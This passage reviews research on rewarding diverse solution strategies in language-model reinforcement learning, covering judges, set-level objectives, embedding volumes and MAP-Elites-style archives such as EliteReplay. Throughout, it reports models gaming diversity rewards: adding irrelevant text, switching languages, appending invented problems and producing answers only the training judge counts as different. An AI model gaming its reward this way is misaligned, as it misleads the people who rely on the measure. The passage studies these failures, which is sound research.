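In both methods the researcher chooses the rule, without input from the person who later uses the model. Hu, Wang and colleagues leave part of the choice to the judge. Their prompt for maths problems tells the judge to state its own classification criteria before grouping the answers, so the criteria could change from one set of answers to the next.

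Researchers' idea of a useful difference between answers can differ from the user's, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. The user asks for the name of one shop to buy a leather wallet from and tells the model to leave out its reasoning. Before Darling training, Llama 70B answered "Amazon" four times. Afterwards it suggested Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy, always with several lines of reasons. Li and colleagues consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully distinct because their reasons differ, although the user had asked the model to omit its reasons.

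Judges make mistakes even with an agreed rule. Darling's writing classifier matched human labels on 78% of test pairs. Its maths classifier scored 89%, but the labels came from Llama, so that figure measures its agreement with another model. Hu, Wang and colleagues report no accuracy for their judges.

People can agree fairly well on strategies. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), pairs of coders sorted human solutions to 30 contest problems and agreed on 93.3% of decisions, once their different names for the same strategy had been matched. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), two annotators labelled each of 80 pairs of correct maths solutions and agreed on 80% of them. A model judge can be reliable on clear cases but poor on borderline ones. GPT-5.2 matched the final human labels on 85% of the same pairs, but it was wrong on two of the 64 pairs on which the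 annotators had agreed and ten of the 16 on which they had disagreed.

Systematic errors in a judge are a bigger problem for training than random ones, because every update reinforces them. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compared GPT-5.6 with human annotators on 60 pairs of English and Chinese solutions and found that its errors were systematic. In one pair, one solution eliminated every option of a multiple-choice question and the other identified the answer directly. The annotators unanimously called the two substantially different, but GPT-5.6 called them the same. A reward based on such a judge would give no credit for the second method.

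*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows how far a judge's consistent error can spread, although its judges assessed correctness rather than diversity. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model trained on its verdicts then refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind, although it retained the knowledge to answer most of them.

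Better judges also need more compute. With eight answers of up to 4,096 tokens each, the judge for Qwen2.5 may have to read up to about 33,000 tokens per problem. The other two models' answers can be five times as long, which raises the maximum to about 164,000. Two further model calls then turn the judge's explanation into a list of cluster numbers. Li and colleagues chose a small classifier because they thought a language-model judge would need too much compute during training.

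### Answers that game the measure

The measures that need the least compute count words or formulas, and a model can score well on them without changing its method. Li and colleagues tried replacing Darling's classifier with the share of four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. On maths problems, pass@1 fell to 22.5%, below the score for plain GRPO. The model had learned to switch languages or to add text after the final answer that was easy to vary but irrelevant to the solution, such as comments on how hard the problem was and what it had learned from it.

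Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, use similar measures in their method, DIVER, but add safeguards. One measure is how little an answer's word sequences overlap with those of the other answers. The other is the share of its formulas that no other answer contains. With d for the diversity score, the reward is

$$r' = r + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}(r=1)\,\min(d,\sigma)$$

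Only correct answers earn the bonus. The cap σ is 0.65, and λ starts at 0.1 and shrinks during training so that variety matters most at the beginning. The bonus is therefore never more than 0.065.

Restricting the bonus to correct answers was essential. When Hu, Zhang and colleagues gave it to all answers, or only to wrong ones, the answers became extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped answers from getting longer, but accuracy remained poor.

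The paper also includes a proof that the bonus can't change which policy is best, but the proof doesn't apply to the reward used in training. Summed over a complete answer, the bonus is proportional to the answer's final diversity score. Two correct answers with diversity scores of 0.2 and 0.6 would each earn 1 without the bonus but earn 1.02 and 1.06 with it, so a policy that was among the best before may no longer be. In practice, the cap and the restriction to correct answers keep the bonus from outweighing correctness.

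DIVER added only about 5% to training time and raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 40.7% to 43.1%, compared with a version of GRPO with looser clipping. But the GRPO model's answers were more diverse on both of DIVER's measures, so the improvement can't simply be due to more diversity of that kind.

Other projects add further defences. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives diversity credit only above a quality threshold and penalises excessive length, the wrong language and stray formatting. In *Poly-EPO* (2026), some policies skipped the reasoning or wrote unintelligible text, and the judge is told to put all such answers in one separate cluster. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026), which trains models to solve industrial optimisation problems, rewards correct answers for using the less common of three named strategies. Within each strategy, it also rewards unusual patterns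 in how the program runs, which a model can't change by rewording its explanation.

### Rewarding what the judge sees

Lee and colleagues tested whether these rewards lead to more strategies. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with DIVER and measured the expected number of different strategies among 16 correct answers to the same problem, using GPT-5.2 as the judge. The untrained model averaged 2.30 strategies, and the model trained with GRPO averaged 1.79. DIVER reached 1.88 with the formula measure but only 1.52 with the text measure. Later in training, 81% of the gain in text diversity came from more variation among answers that used the same approach.

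They then replaced DIVER's measures with a judge, Qwen3.5-35B, which grouped the correct answers by strategy. Each answer in a group of n answers earned a bonus of 1/√n, a smoothed version of 1/√n, or 1/n. GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, served as an independent check.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Strategies by the training judge | Strategies by the independent judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
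| None | 15.2 | 60.3 | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| GRPO | 27.8 | 64.4 | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Bonus of 1/√n | 29.7 | 65.0 | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| Smoothed 1/√n | 29.4 | 64.3 | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| Bonus of 1/n | 29.5 | 66.2 | 1.71 | 1.49 |

All three bonuses left the model with fewer strategies than plain GRPO by the independent judge's count, but with little or no loss by the training judge's count. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to produce answers that only the training judge classified as different. This could start with a single mistake. If eight answers all use strategy A and the judge wrongly labels one as a different strategy, that answer earns a bonus of 1 under the first formula and the other seven earn 0.38 each. Training then reinforces whatever feature of the text caused the error.

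Losing strategies matters because Lee and colleagues also found that, among sets of the same size, those covering more approaches were more likely to yield a correct answer. Their main conclusions held when they repeated the judging with Claude Sonnet 5.

These results weaken the main evidence for the rarity weight, which is its higher pass@k. Two of the three bonuses in the table also raised pass@32 above GRPO's, while the number of strategies fell. However, this is not a direct test of uniqueness-aware reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues added a bonus to the reward, whereas Hu, Wang and colleagues rescale the advantage, and the judge-reward runs used one small model.

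## Scoring a set of answers together

An answer can be correct by itself, but it can only be different from other answers. The rarity weights and bonuses described above compare each answer with its group, yet they still end in a separate reward for each one. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, reward the whole set instead. In their approach, set reinforcement learning, the policy draws n answers independently, a function f scores them together, and training maximises the expected score. Their polychromic objective multiplies the set's average reward by its diversity d, with both between 0 and 1:

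$$f(y_1,\dots,y_n) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(y_i)\Big)\, d(y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

A set of correct answers that all use one method scores low, and so does a varied set of failures.

Suppose each set has two answers, strategies A and B are always correct, and d is the number of distinct strategies divided by two. Two answers by the same strategy score 0.5, and one of each scores 1. If the policy uses B with probability b, a pair contains one of each with probability 2b(1−b), so the expected score is

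$$0.5 + b(1-b)$$

Always using A scores 0.5, using B 10% of the time scores 0.59, and an even mixture scores the maximum, 0.75. The expected reward with a fixed bonus is linear in b, but the set score peaks at an even mixture, so no one has to tune a bonus to get a mixture.

However, the mixture depends on how reliable the strategies are, and the user doesn't choose it. If B is correct only half the time, the best share of B is one third, which gives 83% accuracy, compared with 100% for A alone.

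Hamid and colleagues first tested the objective on small simulated agents that move through rooms to carry out instructions. Two attempts counted as different if they visited different sets of rooms, so the descriptor was exact and needed no judge. On three of five tasks, the success rate was 6 to 7 points above the best baseline, and on the other two it was less than a point below. In a separate test, a model had to name triangles in a graph. The method found more distinct triangles than ordinary PPO training (PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), but slightly fewer of its outputs were valid.

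### Seventy sets from eight answers

Drawing many separate sets for every prompt would be expensive for a language model. *Poly-EPO*, published by an overlapping group in April 2026, reuses the same answers in many sets:

1. The policy writes N = 8 answers to a problem, and a verifier checks them.
2. A language-model judge sorts all eight by strategy in a single call.
3. The program forms every subset of n = 4 answers, of which there are 70, and gives each its polychromic score. The diversity of a subset is its number of distinct strategies divided by four.
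4. Each answer belongs to 35 subsets. Its advantage is the average score of those 35 minus the average score of all 70.
5. The advantage replaces the usual one in a GRPO-style update.

Calculating the 70 scores only takes counting, so the judge accounts for most of the extra computation. The table shows worked examples for three groups of eight answers. In each group, seven answers solve the divisor problem correctly by strategy A, and only the eighth answer differs between groups.

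| Eighth answer | Its advantage | Advantage of each of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, by strategy B | +0.125 | −0.018 |
| Wrong, by strategy B | +0.063 | −0.009 |
| Wrong, by strategy A | −0.031 | +0.004 |

In the first group, Poly-EPO reinforces B, whereas GRPO would learn nothing, with or without the rarity weight.

### Credit for a wrong answer

In the second group, training raises the probability of the only wrong answer and lowers that of the seven correct ones. A subset of four correct A answers scores 1 × 1/4 = 0.25. Replacing one of them with the wrong B answer lowers the average reward to 3/4 but doubles the diversity to 2/4, so the score rises to 0.375. Darling avoids this by multiplying each answer's reward by that answer's diversity.

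Set scoring deliberately gives some wrong answers credit. *Poly-EPO* gives the example of a model that tries dynamic programming on a coding problem and fails the tests. Ordinary training would push it back towards a familiar exhaustive search before it had learned the better method. Adding a diversity bonus to each answer's reward can also protect such attempts, but less reliably. If the bonus is at most 0.5 and the model is right more than half the time, no wrong answer can score above average. Set scoring continues to give wrong answers credit as accuracy improves.

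The same persistence can harm accuracy. Suppose A always works and B never does. With subsets of four, a policy that uses A with probability a has an expected score of

$$0.5\,a - 0.25\,a^4$$

This is largest at a = 0.79. The best policy under the objective therefore uses B, which never works, 21% of the time, and scores 0.298 instead of 0.25. With sets of two, the best policy would never use B, so the set size affects how many failures the objective allows. The problem is smaller where many strategies work, because the model can then get the diversity score with correct answers.

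*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in general, the best policy under a set-level product of reward and diversity need not maximise reward. Its alternative, ROSA, uses several reward functions, each representing something a user might want. Under each function, a set gets the score of its best answer, and the objective is the average of these scores over the functions. Suppose one function accepts only correct A answers and the other accepts only correct B answers. Sets of two again score 0.5 if the policy always answers with A and 0.75 if it mixes A and B evenly, but a strategy that never produces a correct answer now earns nothing.

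ROSA also lets a developer weight the kinds of answer. In this example, if A's reward function has a weight of 0.7, the best share of A is 70%. On maths problems, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues used four reward functions, each accepting correct solutions in a different range of lengths. After ordinary training, the model wrote mostly solutions of 400 to 1,600 characters, while the ROSA model covered all four ranges with no loss of accuracy. However, someone must write a reward function for every kind of answer in advance.

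*SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) has the model read a set of its own attempts and write a final answer. It scores the set by how often that answer is correct, without using a diversity measure. A wrong attempt can receive credit, but only if it helps the model reach the right answer.

### What Poly-EPO's experiments measured

Poly-EPO's judge puts two solutions in the same group only if they share both the overall approach and the technique at every key step. For an equation between two absolute values, splitting into cases and squaring both sides count as different strategies. This rule is finer than the one used by Hu, Wang and colleagues, whose judge ignores sub-steps. An arithmetic mistake does not make a solution a new strategy. Unintelligible answers and bare guesses go in a separate group that adds nothing to a set's diversity.

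The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 maths problems, with the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the judge. The two baselines were GRPO and GRPO+DIV, which used the same judge but added a bonus for rarity to each answer's reward. On six sets of test problems, Poly-EPO's pass@k rose more steeply with k than either baseline's, with gains of up to 20%. Both baselines fell behind the untrained model from as early as k = 32.

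During training, the number of strategies among correct answers declined after about 200 steps with GRPO, stayed roughly level with GRPO+DIV and rose steadily with Poly-EPO. GRPO+DIV is the more informative comparison because it had access to the same strategy labels as Poly-EPO. However, the judge that counted the strategies also supplied the reward, and the tests by Lee, Kim and colleagues suggest that such a count needs an outside check. *Poly-EPO* lists exploitation of the judge as a risk.

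Evidence that doesn't depend on the judge is more indirect. Poly-EPO's answers to the same problem diverged from each other earlier in the text than GRPO's. Its final answers were also more varied, but the most common one was correct at least as often as the baselines'. Some of the difference from GRPO could come from how the training signal was scaled, because the GRPO runs averaged it over each answer's own length and Poly-EPO divided it by a fixed maximum length.

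Two smaller experiments used tasks with unlimited correct solutions, and Poly-EPO found more than five times as many as GRPO. In one, the model had to multiply large numbers by breaking them into parts, and a judge grouped the methods. In the other, it had to find a pair (x, y) satisfying an equation such as y = x² + 3x + 7, and any new pair counted as different. The second rule leaves no room for dispute, but it is a poor measure of variety in strategy, because a model that substitutes x = 1, 2 and 3 gives three different answers by one method.

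### Diversity as a volume

Sorting answers into groups is unnecessary if a program can measure how far apart they are. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, do this in a method called DQO. The matrix L holds the cosine similarities between the answers' embeddings, and the diversity of the set is the determinant of L. For two answers with similarity s,

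$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & s\\ s & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1 - s^2$$

The determinant is 0.19 at s = 0.9 and 1 at s = 0. It equals the squared area of the parallelogram that the two embeddings span, or a squared volume for larger sets. It is zero whenever two answers have the same embedding, whereas average distance can be high even when the set consists of two tight clusters of near-duplicates.

Training on the logarithm of the determinant is unstable, because the logarithm falls without limit as two answers become identical. DQO therefore adds the identity matrix I, and its objective for k answers is

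$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(y_i) + \alpha \log\det(L+I)\Big]$$

minus a KL penalty. For two answers, the logarithm now runs only from 1.10 when they are identical to 1.39 when their similarity is zero. Each answer receives credit for the amount by which it raises the term. Diversity is added to reward here, so a wrong answer can earn diversity credit even if every other answer is wrong too.

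The clearest demonstration asked for a city to visit, 100 times per model.

| Training | Most frequent cities | Different cities | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 2 | 1.1 |
| DQO with average distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37 | 4 | 3.0 |
| DQO with the determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19 | 11 | 4.6 |

For larger tests, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The next table shows results on general instructions, where a reward model scored quality, and on school maths problems. The baseline is PPO for instructions and GRPO for maths. Variety is the number of distinct four-word sequences in ten answers, as a share of all four-word sequences in them. The entropy method comes from Yao and colleagues.

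| | Baseline | Entropy on correct answers | DQO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions: variety | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Instructions: quality of one answer | 5.65 | 4.71 | 5.92 |
| Instructions: best of ten | 8.39 | 7.70 | 8.74 |
| Maths: variety | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Maths: pass@1 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 76.3 |
| Maths: pass@10 | 87.9 | 92.6 | 91.2 |

DQO did well on both tasks, while the entropy method lost quality on instructions. On maths, though, the entropy method had slightly higher pass@1 and pass@10 without using embeddings. DQO's lead over PPO in single-answer quality is also uncertain, because the paper's appendix lists DQO's score as 6.56 instead of 5.92 for what appear to be the same settings.

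### Strategies, or topics and wording

Embeddings easily capture a recommendation of a different city because the topic of the answer changes, but two solutions to the divisor problem share a topic even when their strategies differ. Suppose two wordings of strategy A have a similarity of 0.9, and a solution by A has a similarity of 0.8 with one by B. The determinants are 0.19 and 0.36, so the score favours using a second strategy. But if the model solves the problem by A twice and adds an unrelated paragraph to one solution, the similarity might drop to 0.5. The determinant would then be 0.75, so adding the paragraph would score higher than using a second strategy.

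Models found this shortcut in DQO's training runs. When only the final answer determined the reward, the model solved a problem about coins and then started on an unrelated one about powers of 5. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues tried weighting diversity by how closely the response resembled the prompt, but the model then followed a problem about Bobby's lunch breaks with an invented one about Bobby's dog. They eventually used a reward model that scores the whole response, even for maths.

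The determinant also keeps rewarding differences after the model has no new strategies left to use. If a problem has only two strategies, a count of them stops at two, but varying the wording or content of four answers can still increase their volume. Most of DQO's diversity measures compare words, so they can't show which kind of difference increased. GPT-4o-mini and human raters judged DQO's answers more diverse overall, but the human check covered only 18 prompts, and the raters weren't asked about strategies.

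DQO's results changed little with other general-purpose embedding models. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026), which also uses determinants, found that two embedding models gave very similar results on open-ended text. The choice among such models therefore matters little, but they could all miss differences in strategy. The 2026 paper distinguishes variation in meaning, syntax and style, and covers only the diversity that embeddings can express.

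GCPO, a later method from *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026), removes the credit for wrong answers by multiplying each answer's embedding by its reward, so that a wrong answer adds no volume. It then divides the group's total reward among the correct answers according to how much volume each adds, averaged over every order in which the set could be built up. For example, a group might contain five correct A answers, one correct B answer and two wrong ones. If the A answers had identical embeddings with zero similarity to B's, and the volume term had a weight of 1, each A answer would receive 0.87, the B answer 1.67 and the wrong answers nothing.

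On five maths benchmarks, GCPO averaged 35.3% with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 46.9% with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 32.9% and 44.4% for DQO. In a separate test, removing the link between reward and volume lowered pass@1 from 49.0% to 43.6% and a language model's rating of diversity from 2.58 to 2.47. Replacing the determinant with a simpler measure lowered pass@1 less, to 47.0%, but lowered the diversity rating more, to 1.92. The training signal came from embeddings rather than from that rating, so the volume term seems to encourage some differences that a reader of the solutions would also notice.

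## Archives of different solutions, and their replay in training

The rarity weights and set scores described so far compare an answer only with others drawn in the same group. If no answer in the group uses strategy B, the update does not reinforce B. An archive stores a good example of each kind of solution, so that a search or training program can return to kinds that have become rare.

Archives of this sort come from evolutionary computation, in which a program makes altered copies of candidate solutions, keeps the promising ones and repeats the process many times. Early work on these methods settled most of the design questions that matter here, although it did not involve language models.

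### Searching for novelty

Lehman and Stanley (2011) showed in *Abandoning Objectives* that keeping the candidates closest to a goal can prevent a search from reaching it. They evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze where some dead ends lie close to the goal and the correct route first leads away from it. A search that rewards a short distance to the goal tends to get stuck in those dead ends.

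Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards each candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. The behaviour in this case was the robot's final position. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours μ₁, …, μₖ, taken from the current population and an archive of past discoveries:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

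A robot that stops where many others have stopped gets a low novelty score, even if it is near the goal. Candidates whose novelty exceeds a threshold enter the archive permanently, which makes the search less likely to return to behaviours it has already explored.

On the harder of two mazes, novelty search produced a robot that reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs. The search that rewarded closeness to the goal succeeded in 3 of 40, and random selection in 4. But when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Robots could now leave the maze in endless slightly different directions, and each new final position counted as novel. Similarly, language models trained on crude diversity measures raised their diversity scores by adding irrelevant text to their solutions.

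Rewarding novelty also doesn't select for quality. In *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* (2011), Lehman and Stanley evolved virtual creatures whose bodies differed in features such as height and mass. Most bodies with unusual shapes cannot move. Rewarding speed as well would help, but if all the creatures compete with each other, the search favours whichever body makes speed easiest. Lehman and Stanley therefore compared each creature's performance only with that of the creatures most similar in shape. This local competition produced a wider range of creatures that could move well, although the best of them were less fit than the best from global competition.

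### One insertion by hand

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune published four years later, has a simpler form of local competition. It divides the space of descriptors into a grid and keeps one solution, the elite, in each cell. The program fills some cells with random solutions and then repeats four steps:

1. Selection: pick an elite at random.
2. Variation: make a randomly altered copy of it.
3. Evaluation: measure the copy's performance and its descriptor.
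4. Insertion: put the copy in the cell that matches its descriptor if that cell is empty or the copy performs better than the current elite. Otherwise discard it.

Suppose a robot's descriptor is its height and weight, with two levels of each, and its performance is its speed in metres per second. The archive has four cells, three of which contain elites.

| Cell | Speed of elite before | New robot | Speed of elite after |
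|---|---|---|---|
| Short and light | 1.2 | – | 1.2 |
| Tall and light | Empty | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Short and heavy | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Tall and heavy | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.7 |

The program picks the short, light robot and lengthens its legs. The copy is tall and light, and moves at only 0.3. It still enters the archive because its cell is empty. The table lists two more copies. One replaces the short, heavy elite. The other is faster than two of the elites, but the program discards it because it is slower than the elite in its own cell.

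Keeping the slow robot may be useful later, because a poor solution in one cell can be an ancestor of a good one in another. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of elites in an experiment with small neural networks and found that their lineages often crossed many regions of the grid. In the same experiment, MAP-Elites filled more cells than novelty search with local competition, and its best solution was better than that of an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. Mouret and Clune describe these results as preliminary.

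Some cells may stay empty, either because no such solution exists or because the search failed to find one. The program can't directly construct a solution for an empty cell, because nobody knows in advance which designs will have the features that cell requires.

The archive is itself the intended result. *Multi-Emitter MAP-Elites* (Cully, 2021) gives the example of a damaged robot that can switch to another method from the archive when its usual method no longer works.

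### Axes in plain words

It is much harder to write a program that measures how tragic a story's ending is than one that measures a robot's weight. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) used language models for the variation and evaluation steps of MAP-Elites. The user names an axis in ordinary words, such as "romance or horror". One model writes a new text based on examples from the archive, and another rates the text's quality and its position on the axis.

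To score quality, the program prompts the second model with a question, such as whether the text is a good story about a spy and a politician, and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". To place the text on an axis, it compares the probabilities of the axis's two ends. These probabilities do not change evenly with a reader's impressions, so Bradley and colleagues made the cells narrower towards the ends of each axis.

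They tested the method on opinions about eating vegetables and on short stories that varied in genre, ending or both. Their main measure, the QD score, is the sum of the quality ratings of the best text in each cell. The method scored significantly higher than all the alternatives by the model's ratings. People then rated selections of the texts without knowing which method had produced them. The human QD score in the table uses these raters' quality scores and categories.

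| Method | Human QD score | Human quality rating | Agreement between people and model on category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt with examples, sampled repeatedly | 0.767 | 4.133 | 0.800 |
| Search for quality only | 0.650 | 3.533 | 0.633 |
| Quality-diversity search | 0.772 | 3.900 | 0.833 |

The archive method clearly beat the search for quality alone, but its lead over repeated sampling from a fixed prompt almost disappeared, and people rated the fixed prompt's texts higher on average. The raters were co-authors and selected colleagues. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search sometimes exploited the rating model, because human and model ratings agreed less on the texts the model rated highest.

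A second experiment used GPT-4 to write poems in five genres and five tones, which makes 25 cells. With 200 attempts and ratings out of ten, the archive method scored 130 and independent requests for a poem scored 76. The archive method still left some cells empty, including limericks. Bradley and colleagues then told the model which genre and tone to aim for at each step. This version did about as well as asking for a poem in a randomly chosen genre and tone, with no archive. When a model can produce every kind of output on request, most of the gain may come from naming the kind in the prompt.

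The user also has to think of the right axes. When the axis was whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, which first appeared in 2023, removed the need to name axes. Their method asks which of two solutions is more like a third. It then trains a function that gives each solution a position z in a space with few dimensions, and those dimensions become the axes of the archive. If solution 1 is more like solution 2 than solution 3, the training loss is

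$$\max\big(0,\ m + D(z_1,z_2) - D(z_1,z_3)\big)$$

where D is distance and m a chosen margin. The loss reaches zero once solution 3 is farther from solution 1 than solution 2 is, by at least m.

In a user study of generated images, 58.4% of responses preferred the set from this method and 31.9% preferred the set from ordinary sampling with selection for quality. The method's set was judged more varied in 66.7% of responses, and the other set in 24.8%. The similarity judgements used in the search came from a model trained on human data, because asking people would have been slow. Learned axes also have no names, so someone who wants the landscape to vary but the animal to stay the same cannot directly specify that.

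### An archive of database queries

Both methods use the archive to collect outputs without changing the model that generates them. EliteReplay (Moussa et al., October 2026) uses an archive to change how a model learns. It uses the model to search for different correct solutions before reinforcement learning begins, then shows the model those solutions throughout training.

The task is to translate a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. SQL suits the purpose because a program can run a query and check the result, and because different queries can often produce the same result. For example, one of the paper's test questions asks for the names of the friends of a high school student called Kyle. A query can join the student and friendship tables, or it can look up Kyle's ID in an inner query and pass it to an outer one.

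The archive covers 1,000 of the 5,000 training questions from BIRD, a collection built on real databases. The model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, first writes eight queries for each question, and those that return the correct result become seeds.

A larger model, the labeller, creates the list of approaches by describing up to 1,000 of the seeds in a sentence each and merging the descriptions. The result was 24 approaches, including "existence check", which tests whether related records exist, and "sort and limit", which ranks the results and keeps the first few. A query's cell depends on its approach label and on structural features such as joins and inner queries.

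The search then follows the MAP-Elites loop, but is more directed than the original. For each question, the labeller proposes up to eight approaches that might work. The program picks one that the archive lacks, preferring those it has tried least often. It gives the untrained model the question, the target approach and an existing elite, and asks for a correct query with a substantially different structure. For the question about Kyle, the elite might be the query with joins and the target a nested query.

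If the new query returns the correct result, it is assigned to the cell for the approach it uses, even if the prompt asked for another. It fills the cell if it is empty, and otherwise replaces the current elite only if it is shorter. Correct queries in the same cell are therefore compared only by length. Someone who cares about running time might prefer a different elite, because a short query isn't always fast.

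Each question gets eight rounds of eight attempts after the seeds, or 72 candidates in all.

| Stage | Candidates so far | Occupied cells |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 8,000 | 1,132 |
| After two rounds | 24,000 | 1,744 |
| After four rounds | 40,000 | 2,125 |
| After eight rounds | 72,000 | 2,708 |

Of the 72,000 candidates, 38,139 were correct. More sampling alone would have produced some of the growth in the table, so Moussa and colleagues also drew 72,000 ordinary samples for the same questions and built a second archive from them. On the 547 questions for which both archives had at least two queries, pairs of queries for the same question had different structures 66.2% of the time in the elite archive and 45.5% of the time in the ordinary one.

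The final replay set has 1,500 queries for 780 questions, fewer than two per question on average. It has nothing for the other 220.

### Mixing replay with GRPO

At each training step, the model answers 128 questions eight times each, and GRPO computes its loss from these answers as usual. The program also draws a batch E of 128 archived queries, balanced across questions and cells. The replay loss is

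$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}} = -\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi(y \mid x)$$

This is ordinary supervised learning. The loss falls as the model gives the archived queries a higher probability, and dividing by the length |y| stops long queries from counting for more. The two losses combine with a fixed weight μ of 0.05:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\mu)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}$$

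Replay can support strategies that are too rare for GRPO to reinforce, because it raises the probability of an archived query whether or not the model has sampled anything like it. Over 100 training steps, the program draws 12,800 archived queries, so each of the 1,500 is drawn about 8.5 times on average.

Having one elite per cell also affects the mix that replay favours. Suppose a question has one archived query by strategy A and one by strategy B, of equal length, and the model always writes one of these two texts. If b is the probability of B, the average replay loss is proportional to

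$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-b) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log b$$

which is lowest at b = 0.5. If the archive instead held ten unsorted samples, nine by A and one by B, and replay drew them equally often, the loss would be lowest at b = 0.1. Sorting by strategy thus makes replay pull towards an even mixture, while unsorted samples would reproduce the imbalance of the untrained model. With a weight of only 0.05, GRPO can still move the model a long way from either.

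With replay, the model also cannot exploit a judge, because the labeller in EliteReplay finishes its work before training starts. The labeller can put a query in the wrong cell, but the model cannot increase its reward by causing such mistakes.

### Counting strategies with U@k

Moussa and colleagues tested whether replay preserved different solutions by measuring U@k, the expected number of different strategies among the correct answers in k samples.

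Suppose a model has produced n samples for a question, and $c_s$ of them are correct and use strategy s. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose k of the n samples, and $\binom{n-c_s}{k}$ of those choices leave strategy s out. The probability that s appears at least once is therefore one minus the ratio of the two. The expected number of strategies is the sum of these probabilities:

$$\text{U@}k = \sum_s\left[1 - \binom{n-c_s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

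The sum is valid even though the strategies compete for the same k places, because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations.

If three of four correct samples use strategy A and one uses B, all six possible pairs contain an A, so A contributes 1. Three of the pairs contain no B, so B contributes 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. U@2 is therefore 1.5, while pass@2 is 1. If all four samples used A, pass@2 would still be 1, but U@2 would fall to 1.

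U@k depends on accuracy, as does effective diversity, the measure by Shypula and colleagues that counts only good answers. Adding four wrong samples to the example lowers U@2 to 0.89, although the correct answers are as varied as before. A model can therefore raise its U@k just by making fewer mistakes, so differences in U@k reflect diversity most clearly when the models have similar accuracy.

When k equals n, the formula reduces to a count of the strategies found. The paper's main figures use 128 samples and k = 128, so a strategy that appears once in 128 attempts counts as much as one that appears fifty times.

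To avoid relying on the labeller, Moussa and colleagues define a query's strategy by its syntax tree, a diagram of how the query's parts fit together. A program extracts features such as joins, inner queries and sorting from the tree, and ignores superficial differences such as the names given to tables.

### Accuracy and variety after training

The comparison includes plain GRPO and three methods meant to protect variety or pass@k. MaxRL gives more weight to hard questions by dividing advantages by the average reward instead of the standard deviation. DPH-F penalises departures from the untrained model on questions the model already answers reliably. SetPO adds a bonus for answers that increase their group's diversity, measured by embeddings.

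The table shows results on 1,534 BIRD test questions. Its last two rows show variants of EliteReplay. The first replays the archive of ordinary samples, and the second trains on the elite archive before reinforcement learning and then stops using it.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@128 | Strategies in 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | – | 67.9 | 3.0 |
| MaxRL | – | 73.7 | 6.2 |
| EliteReplay | 52.5 | 74.8 | 9.1 |
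| Replay of ordinary samples | 51.7 | 75.6 | 7.4 |
| Elite archive first, then GRPO | 56.9 | 68.5 | 3.0 |

Before training, the model had a pass@1 of 25.3% and a pass@128 of 73.6%. All the main methods raised pass@1 to between 52% and 56%, so accuracy explains little of the difference in the number of strategies. The advantage over MaxRL in pass@128 is small, at about 1.1 points, which is also roughly the standard error of each of the two figures with 1,534 questions. The difference of almost three strategies per question is far more substantial.

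EliteReplay also did well on Spider, a collection whose databases are not in the training data. Its pass@128 was 93.2%, compared with 86.9% for the best rival, and it found 9.4 strategies per question, compared with 5.3.

Most of the gain came from replaying ordinary correct samples from the untrained model. This raised the number of strategies from GRPO's 3.0 to 7.4, and the search for different approaches added another 1.7. A developer could therefore get most of the gain without the more elaborate search, and ordinary samples gave a slightly higher pass@128 than the search did. Replay has to continue during training, because training on the archive only beforehand left no more strategies than plain GRPO (last row).

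Replay somewhat lowers accuracy on the first attempt. As the weight μ rose from 0.02 to 0.15, pass@1 on BIRD fell from 53.4% to 50.3%. Pass@128 peaked at the chosen weight of 0.05. At 0.02 it was 73.1%, slightly below MaxRL's.

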